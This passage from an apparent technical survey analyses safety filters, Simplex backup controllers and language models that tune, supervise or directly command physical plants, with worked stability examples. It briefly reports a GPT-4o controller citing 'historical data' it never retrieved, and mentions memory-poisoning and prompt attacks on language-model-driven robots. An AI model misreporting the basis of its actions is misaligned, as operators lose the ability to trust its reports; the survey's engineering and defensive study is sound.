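The scalar plant reaches any commanded speed at once, but a car takes time to slow down. Let d be the distance to a wall, v the speed towards it, and 1 the maximum deceleration. Reusing the earlier cap gives the rule v ≤ 2d, which permits a speed of 2 at a distance of 1. Keeping to the rule from there requires a deceleration of 4, which exceeds the maximum, so the optimization has no solution. The car hits the wall at a speed of about 1.4 even under full braking.

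Hobbs and colleagues give the correct safe set for this problem, v² ≤ 2d, which contains exactly the states from which full braking is enough. For more complicated plants, the remedy is to check in advance that the actuators can enforce the limits. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides such checks for linear plants. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) builds a barrier function from a set in which the available commands can always keep the state.

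Errors in the plant model also weaken the guarantee. If the filter's model omits a steady push of 0.1 on the scalar plant, an agent that keeps demanding full speed ends up at x = 1.05. The violation is small because the condition also drives the state back towards the safe set from outside. Ames and colleagues stress this property. If the designer knows that the push never exceeds 0.1, lowering the cap by 0.1 keeps the state within the limit. Wabersich and colleagues likewise guarantee their limits for disturbances of bounded size.

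An unmodelled delay can do more damage, because the filter is a feedback controller. While the agent pushes against the limit and the plant responds τ seconds late, the remaining distance h to the limit obeys dh/dt = −αh(t − τ). This is the crossover model's loop with crossover frequency α. With α = 2, a delay above 0.18 seconds makes the state overshoot the limit, and a delay above 0.79 seconds keeps it from settling there.

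### The region from which a backup can recover

Full braking is a simple backup controller. In the Simplex architecture, the agent has control until its next command would take the plant out of the region from which the backup can recover. A decision module then gives control to the backup. On the F-16, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

A state is recoverable if the backup controller, starting there, can keep the plant within its limits until it reaches a smaller set of states where the backup can hold it indefinitely. A state can satisfy every limit without being recoverable. For example, a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour has not hit the wall but cannot stop in time. Before each command is applied, the safety filter predicts the next state and accepts the command only if that state is recoverable.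 The backup can therefore still keep the plant within its limits after any accepted command, however the agent chose it.

Designers can compute part of the region in advance from a Lyapunov function for the plant under the backup. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, position x and speed v must both stay between −1 and 1, and the backup gives dv/dt = −x − v. The function

V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v²

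then decreases at a rate of 0.2x² + 2v². The states with V ≤ 1 all satisfy the limits, and they fill 69 per cent of the permitted square.

Alternatively, the filter can simulate the backup controller from each predicted state during operation. This finds recoverable states that the ellipse leaves out, such as x = 1 at rest, where V is 1.2. But a simulation checks the path only at separate moments, and model errors matter more the longer the manoeuvre lasts.

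Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, do the heavy computation before the system runs. They certify a small core region in which neighbouring paths converge, then enlarge it using guaranteed bounds on sets of paths that lead into the core. Their decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, and it protected a real robot whose main controller was trained by behaviour cloning.

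The state also moves between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the usual allowance for this, which is to shrink the region by the maximum rate of change times the length of a time step. For a robot that moves at up to 2 metres per second and checks its state ten times a second, the margin is 0.2 metres.

### A blended backup in flight

An abrupt handover is unpleasant for a pilot. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, mix the two commands instead:

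u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βh).

The backup is a level 180-degree turn, and h measures how close its simulated path comes to breaking a limit. λ is nearly zero far from any limit, where the pilot has almost full control, and reaches 1 on the edge of the recoverable region. The constant β sets how late the backup takes over.

The X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, flew 14 tests in September 2024 with the pilot deliberately trying to exceed the limits. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits but exceeded a 4 g load limit by fractions of a g, because the real actuators behave in more complex ways than the model assumes. A margin on the commanded load or a better actuator model would correct this.

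While the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently as λ rose and fell. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this motion by giving the backup controller more authority near the limit, but they chose to leave the pilot more control. The flight was safe in the theorem's sense even though the loop of pilot, filter and aircraft oscillated.

### Giving control back

Suppose an agent in the scalar loop always commands u = 1, while the backup commands u = −x. The module switches to the backup at x = 0.95 and returns control to the agent at x = 0.85. The state then cycles between those values indefinitely, about five times per unit of time, although the backup alone would bring it to zero. With a single threshold for both switches, control can switch back and forth at every check, which wears out actuators.

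In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) require the backup to keep control for a minimum dwell time. With a dwell time of 3 in this example, x falls to about 0.05 before the agent drives it back to 0.95. Control switches less often, but x swings more widely.

Dwell-time theorems prove stability when every controller is stable and the switches are far enough apart, but an unmodelled agent does not meet the first condition. A proof of convergence could instead require V to be lower at each switch than at the one before and to approach zero, but the agent would then have less and less room to act. The loop as a whole can be safe without being stable, although Jäger and colleagues call stability a necessary condition for safety. Their condition is reasonable for the backup, which has to bring the plant to a state it can hold.

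People also react to being overridden, and may turn the safety layer off, after which no theorem about it applies. While the F-16 system was in development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and counted an intervention as justified only if less than 1.5 seconds remained to start the recovery.

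### When the autopilot is the untrusted agent

Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, reverse the roles, so that the pilot is in effect the backup. The elevator command is the sum of the pilot's and the autopilot's commands, and the filter restricts only the autopilot's. Switching off the autopilot's contribution always satisfies the constraints, so the optimization always has a solution.

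Their pilot responds to the pitch error according to

H = 3(1 + 0.2s)/(1 + 0.6s),

and their measure of workload is the square of the pilot's command plus the square of its rate of change. In their earlier design, the filter kept workload within a range that it calculated from the aircraft's actual state. A faulty autopilot changes that state, which shifts the permitted range, and the filter goes on accepting the faulty commands. Uzun and Yildiz call this safety drift.

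The new design calculates the permitted workload range from a simulation of the same pilot flying without the autopilot. Two barrier functions keep workload between the lower and upper limits. A third keeps eᵀWe ≤ η², where e is the difference between the real and simulated states. The design uses a matrix W for which eᵀWe cannot grow while the autopilot is off, so eᵀWe acts much like a Lyapunov function for the pilot and aircraft. The bound on e also limits how far the real and simulated workloads can differ, which determines the width of the permitted range.

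In the simulation, an F-16 follows a moving pitch target, and the autopilot joins after ten seconds. The table gives the change in root-mean-square tracking error compared with the pilot alone.

| Autopilot | Without filter | With filter | Time the filter changed the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | −30% | −13% | 58% |
| Drifting steadily | +14% | +1% | 100% |
| Stuck at a fixed command | +8% | −0.5% | 100% |
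| Commands reversed | +62% | +11% | 67% |
| Commands 35 times too strong | +77% | −13% | 97% |

The filter removed most of the harm from every fault, including the last, which makes the loop unstable without the filter. It also removed more than half the benefit of a working autopilot. The command was usually restricted by the third barrier, which limits any departure from what the pilot would have done alone, including an improvement.

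As with the adaptive autopilots discussed earlier, the proof relies on a model of the person: it assumes that the pilot follows the equation above, with constant parameters, and can stabilize the aircraft alone. The equation includes a lag but no pure reaction delay, remnant or adaptation. The filter also requires the target and its rates of change as inputs, which in ordinary flight may be known only to the pilot.

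The design also does not correct the simulated flight with measurements from the real one. A gust, or a pilot who departs from the equation, would make the real flight differ from the simulated one even with the autopilot off, and switching the autopilot off might then no longer satisfy the barriers. Uzun and Yildiz used the same pilot equation in the design and in the tests, so their results do not show how much mismatch the filter can tolerate.

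## Language models that set or replace the controller

The filters in the previous section treat the agent as a source of arbitrary commands. Engineers can often prove more when the agent is a language model, because they decide how much of the loop it controls. The model can write a controller that they verify before use. It can also adjust the goals or settings of a fast conventional controller while the loop runs, or issue the commands itself. Du and Chan survey all three kinds of work and argue that the available guarantee weakens as the model controls the actuators more directly.

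### Writing a controller that engineers verify

When a language model only writes the controller before the loop starts, conventional stability theory applies in full. For example, the model might propose gains for a PID controller, the standard industrial design, whose command is a weighted sum of the error, its integral and its rate of change. An engineer can compute the phase margin from those gains and the plant's equations. If the proposal is bad, the model only has to make another attempt.

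Language models fairly often propose bad controller designs. In *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026), hosted language models tuned PID controllers for 200 simulated processes with delays. The models reached an acceptable design in 75 to 89 per cent of the simpler cases and 77 to 79 per cent of the others. The paper advises factories to keep an analytical and closed-loop check, since its tests left out measurement noise, actuator limits and errors in the process model. *Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design* (2026) reports a success rate of 94.8 per cent for the best of six models, but its criteria screen designs for feasibility and do not verify their safety.

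A language model may not be the best tool for tuning a controller. *Numbers Beat Words* (2026) compares it with a method that calculates the gains directly from one recording of the plant. The direct method succeeded in all ten runs, and its results varied less than the language model's. The language model's reliability depended partly on a number that the prompt happened to supply. These results fit the view in *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) that such models extend what control engineers can do rather than replace them.

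The number of attempts matters if the check consists of test runs instead of a proof. As in the earlier example, a controller that fails in 0.1 per cent of runs has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If the model submits 20 such controllers, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The design that passes then needs new test runs, separate from those used to select it.

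### Changing the settings of a running controller

A language model can also supervise. A conventional controller runs many times a second, and the model changes its parameters now and then, for instance lowering a speed limit after reading a weather report. Du and Chan write the parameters as

θ(t_k) = Λ(D(t_k), c(t_k)).

Here t_k is the time of the k-th call to the model, D is the recorded data, c is the context (instructions and earlier exchanges), and Λ is the language model. Until the next call, the fast controller computes its command from the current state and these fixed parameters:

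u(t) = κ(x(t); θ(t_k)).

The calls to the language model come at irregular intervals, each at least as long as the model takes to answer. Du and Chan point out that this is the structure of a networked control system, in which sensors and controllers exchange messages over an imperfect link. Engineers have theorems about such systems, so the survey translates each weakness of the language model into a familiar fault of these systems. The last column of the table lists where the translation is inexact.

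| Language model | Networked control system | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to answer | Delay | The time may depend on what the plant is doing |
| Failed or timed-out call | Lost packet, so the old parameters stay in force | An outage can lose hundreds of calls in a row |
| Answer made of discrete tokens | Quantisation (rounding) | Rounding always gives a nearby value, but sampling tokens need not |
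| Wrong answer | Disturbance | The error may depend on the state |

If the language model sets a target temperature, a lost call to the model is usually harmless because the fast controller keeps regulating. If the model sets the heater's power directly, a lost call leaves the heater running at its last level.

Wrong answers are harder to deal with. Du and Chan split the parameters into an ideal value and an error, θ = θ* + δ, and treat the effect of δ as a disturbance to the fast loop. They then rely on input-to-state stability. A system dx/dt = f(x, d) with disturbance d has this property if

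|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(max |d|)

for every starting state and every bounded disturbance. The function β increases with the size of the starting state and shrinks to zero as time passes. The function γ is zero for a zero disturbance and increases from there. So the effect of the start fades, and what remains is no larger than the disturbance warrants.

A heated room shows how this works. Let the fast controller bring the temperature x to the set-point θ according to dx/dt = −a(x − θ), and let the ideal set-point θ* be constant. The deviation e = x − θ* obeys de/dt = −ae + aδ, which gives

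|e(t)| ≤ |e(0)|e^(−at) + max |δ|.

If the model's set-point is always within 2 degrees of the ideal, the room temperature settles to within 2 degrees of the ideal, regardless of how the errors vary.

For the general case, Du and Chan assume that a parameter error δ changes the command by at most a constant L times the size of δ. If δ is bounded, the disturbance to the command is too, and an input-to-state stable fast loop then deviates by a bounded amount. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", so each design needs its own proof that the fast loop is input-to-state stable and that δ is bounded. They add that nobody can bound δ in general, because a language model can be just as confident when it is wrong.

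### When the model's error is part of the loop

The constant L does not exist if θ is a controller gain, because the effect of an error in θ grows with the state. For example, in the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u with u = −θx and an ideal gain of 3, an error of δ changes the command by −δx. If the model sets the gain to 0.5, the error is −2.5, the loop becomes dx/dt = 0.5x, and any nonzero x grows exponentially. Even if a designer restricts the model to gains that have each passed a stability test, switching between them can destabilize a plant with several state variables, as it did with the two alternating controllers described earlier.

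Set-points look safer, and for a model that never sees the result of its choices they are. But most supervisors do see it. Suppose the heating has an unknown constant offset b, because its thermostat hangs near a window, so the room settles at θ + b. The model reads the true room temperature at each call, compares it with the desired temperature r, and moves the set-point by g times the error e = r − x:

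θ(k+1) = θ(k) + g·e(k).

The inner loop is fast enough for the room to settle before the next call. The error then follows

e(k+1) = (1 − g)·e(k).

The error shrinks to zero if g is between 0 and 2. At g = 1 the model corrects the whole error in one call, at g = 1.5 the error halves and changes sign at every call, and above 2 it grows.

In the disturbance model, the ideal set-point for this loop is r − b, so the language model's error δ is θ − (r − b), which is x − r. This equals the room's error apart from the sign. Assuming a bound on δ therefore means assuming the result that the proof was supposed to establish.

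A late reading makes matters worse. If the temperature that the model uses is one call old, the error follows

e(k+1) = e(k) − g·e(k−1).

Substituting e(k) = z^k gives z² − z + g = 0. Above g = ¼ the two solutions are complex and have magnitude √g, so the loop is stable only for g between 0 and 1. A gain of 1.5, which halved the error when the reading was fresh, makes the swings grow by about 22 per cent per call. With a reading two calls old, the upper limit on g falls to about 0.62.

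The inner loop is stable throughout, and making it faster would not help, since the calculation already assumes that it settles between calls. Du and Chan's principle that the fast controller should provide the stability guarantee holds only if the slow corrections are also small enough. An engineer can estimate g by changing the temperature stated in the prompt and recording how far the set-point moves, much as experimenters measure a pilot's gain. Like a pilot's gain, g may change with the instructions.

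### Language models at the controls of slow plants

When a language model issues the commands itself, they reach the plant without passing through a certified controller. Researchers have mostly tried this on plants that are slow and settle by themselves. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 control of two small laboratory heaters, one of them cooled by a fan, and asked it to keep their average temperature steady. Other software agents checked each proposal and sent unsuitable ones back for revision. Vyas and Mercangöz also ran the task on a simulation that paused for 30 seconds while the model worked.

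In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026) used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to fertilize and irrigate a simulated wheat field for 241 days. They compared it with a network trained in the simulator by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

| Plant | Measure | Language model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaters, real | time-weighted error | 1.03 | 0.76 (PID) |
| Heaters, simulated | time-weighted error | 0.62 | 0.21 (PID) |
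| Wheat, conditions the network had trained on | yield, kg per hectare | 4,152 | 5,976 (trained network) |
| Wheat, new weather, place and soil | yield, kg per hectare | 6,519 | 110 (trained network) |

The PID controller did better on both versions of the heater task. The model took an average of 34 seconds to answer on the real heaters, with a range of 11 to 73 seconds, compared with an average of 12 seconds in the simulation. Vyas and Mercangöz explain that the real heaters kept following the old command while the model worked, so the temperatures no longer matched those in its input, and this mismatch led to more rounds of revision. The delay therefore depended on how the temperatures changed, which a calculation with a fixed delay ignores. The heaters tolerate such delays because they are stable without control. An agent that responds only to the error, with a 34-second delay, would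 fail on an unstable plant if deviations grew by a factor of e in less than 34 seconds.

GPT-3.5 was also poor at physics. In one case, it predicted that a heater would warm by 3.7 degrees between the third and thirtieth seconds, while the equations gave 0.5 degrees. The error arose partly because the model ignored heat losses. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so this is weak evidence of what current models can calculate.

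The language model did far better than the network on wheat once conditions changed, but most of that contrast probably comes from the network having trained on a single year's weather at a single site. The network's yield of 110 kilograms is close to total crop failure. In both settings, the language model used less than 28 per cent as much water and as much of each fertilizer as the network. Kaushik and colleagues give one figure per condition and no spread between repeated runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Each season took 964 calls to the model, and a fixed rule checked every action against permitted amounts.

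Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, let GPT-4o run the heater and fan of an acrylic greenhouse, about half a metre across, with a living plant inside. *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025) compares GPT-4o with two other controllers in the same kind of greenhouse. Model predictive control, which uses a model of the greenhouse to plan ahead and replans at every step, had the lowest average error. GPT-4o's results varied widely with the prompt and the tools it could call. But the thermometer was uncertain by half a degree, and the paper concludes that no controller was clearly best.

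The biggest reported benefit comes from a trial in a real office. *ThermoLLM* (2026) reports that a language model cut energy use there by 47.9 per cent and discomfort by 26.3 per cent compared with the baseline. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review, adds that the trial lasted about seven and a half weeks and kept people in the loop. Of the 15 control papers in the review, only the two on this office are close to practical use. The trial is good evidence about energy but barely tests stability, because an uncontrolled building just drifts towards the outdoor temperature.

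### Robots that act on old pictures

Robot arms leave a model much less time to answer. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's next movements. *DEFLECT* (2026) reports that π0.5, a widely used VLA, takes 57, 79 and 152 milliseconds to answer on three different graphics cards. At 30 commands a second, these delays last two, three and five control steps. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) puts the time available at 33 milliseconds or less for tasks with a lot of physical contact.

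Many simulated tests hide this delay. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) points out that RoboTwin, a common robot simulator, pauses the world while the model computes. In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead kept the simulated world moving while the model computed. They added a chosen latency to three VLAs whose targets moved at constant speed, and ran each condition 200 times.

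When a plate moved at 0.1 metres per second, a latency of 100 milliseconds cut π0.5's success at setting a bowl on it from 71.5 to 40.5 per cent. Success at picking a bowl off a moving cabinet fell less, from 86.5 to 74.0 per cent. With 200 runs the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so neither drop is likely to be due to chance. When the target was almost still, even 200 milliseconds of latency changed success by only a few points.

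Wen and colleagues trace the losses to two effects. The robot stops while it waits for an answer, and the pictures behind each movement get older. If the robot carries out H commands per answer and the latency lasts L steps, the average command relies on a picture that is

(H − 1)/2 + L

steps old. In these tests H was 5 and a step took 50 milliseconds, so a latency of 100 milliseconds doubled the average age from 100 to 200 milliseconds. In 200 milliseconds the plate moves 2 centimetres, and the bowl has to land within about 3 centimetres of its centre.

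Latency turns out to act much like a faster target. To predict the success rate at a given speed, Wen and colleagues read the zero-latency curve at that speed multiplied by

1 + a·(s − s₀)/s₀ + b·I/H,

where s is the average age of the pictures, s₀ its value without latency and I the number of steps spent waiting per answer. They fitted a and b separately for each model and task. For π0.5 and the plate, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32, so a latency of 100 milliseconds makes a plate moving at 0.1 metres per second as hard to hit as one moving at about 0.15. For π0.5, these predictions were off by 5.7 percentage points (root mean square) at latencies that they had not used for fitting.

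The robot can keep moving if it requests the next answer before it has used up the last one. At a latency of 200 milliseconds, requesting early raised π0.5's success at dropping a package into a moving basket from 48.5 to 81.5 per cent. The pictures were just as old as before, so the gain came from removing the pauses. A third model, GR00T N1.7, gained only two points from the same change, so the change has to be tested on the model that will use it.

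Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared four ways of compensating for the delay. On one set of simulated tasks, the best was a small extra network that corrects each command as it goes out. It kept the success rate above 90 per cent with delays of up to eight steps. This resembles the supervisory design, in which a slow model makes proposals and a faster component corrects them. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) reports a way to raise π0.5's output rate on a server from 8.7 to 19.7 per second, but communication and control overheads still made steady tracking at 20 hertz less reliable.

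Direct comparisons with conventional controllers are rare here because a conventional controller usually needs the objects' positions as input. *SkipVLA* (2026) comes close by using a classical motion planner for part of each task. In three real pick-and-place tasks with 20 trials each, the combination succeeded more often and used less time and energy than the vision-language-action model alone. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), the success rates of learned controllers on a low-cost arm ranged from 0–10 per cent at sorting by colour to 70–95 per cent at moving a pen. Each rate comes from 20 attempts, and 19 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 75 and 99.9 per cent.

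A success rate also doesn't measure stability. A robot can fail with a stable loop, by putting the bowl down beside the plate and stopping, or succeed after swinging back and forth over the plate. VLAs learn by imitation, so they need the test described earlier for copied controllers, which measures whether a deviation shrinks.

### Prompts, memory, updates and rare errors

In the greenhouse, rewording the prompt changed the control law. Rasheed and colleagues told GPT-4o either to match the target temperature exactly or to make minimal fan use its first priority. Under the second prompt, versions of the controller that could test their commands on a prediction model used the fan less and let the error grow when the target fell, because the fan was the main means of cooling. The researchers intended that effect, but a careless edit could have a similar one, and a stability test covers only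 the prompt used in the test.

They also describe a failure that no limit on the size of the command would have caught. The model had to warm the greenhouse from 28.4 to 31 degrees, using records of an earlier experiment as a guide. When the database query failed, the model set the heater to 75 per cent and switched on the fan, which blows in cooler air, citing "historical data" it had never retrieved.

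The model's memory is also part of the loop's state, and a wrong diagnosis that stays in its input can bias every later answer. Du and Chan bound the probability that an error exceeds a given size, but a bound for one call does not determine how often many errors occur in a row. An error rate measured in ordinary use also does not apply when an attacker chooses the input. Du and Chan cite demonstrations in which attackers planted false entries in an agent's memory, and others in which they used prompts to make robots controlled by language models act unsafely.

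Changing the model can also make control worse. On the simulated heaters, the error was 0.62 with GPT-3.5, 0.82 with the newer GPT-4o and 2.12 with a small LLaMA model run locally. A more capable model can evidently do worse at a particular task, at least with the same prompts.

Rare large errors remain a problem even if none of this changes, because input-to-state stability depends on the largest disturbance in the run, not the typical one. If each call independently has a one in a thousand chance of producing an error above the assumed bound, then at one call a minute, the chance of at least one such error in a day is 76 per cent. Testing cannot easily rule out such a rate. Even if all 964 calls in a wheat season had been independent and free of large errors, the rate could still be as high as about one in 300.

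Limiting how far the set-point can move per call helps with large errors and with the delayed set-point loop. Suppose software limits each move to at most c, and assume only that the model moves the set-point in the direction that would correct the error in its reading, which is one call old. When the error changes sign, it is at most c in the new direction. The next correction is still based on the old sign and can add up to another c, but the ones after that are in the right direction. After the first sign change, the error therefore never exceeds 2c, whatever the gain g. With a limit of half a degree, the room then stays within 1 degree of its target, though it may keep oscillating.

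This argument requires a bound on the model's errors in direction rather than on its accuracy. Such a bound is easier to test but still not guaranteed. Each call in the wrong direction can add another half degree. Ten such calls in a row could add 5 degrees, and one false entry in the model's memory could cause all ten.
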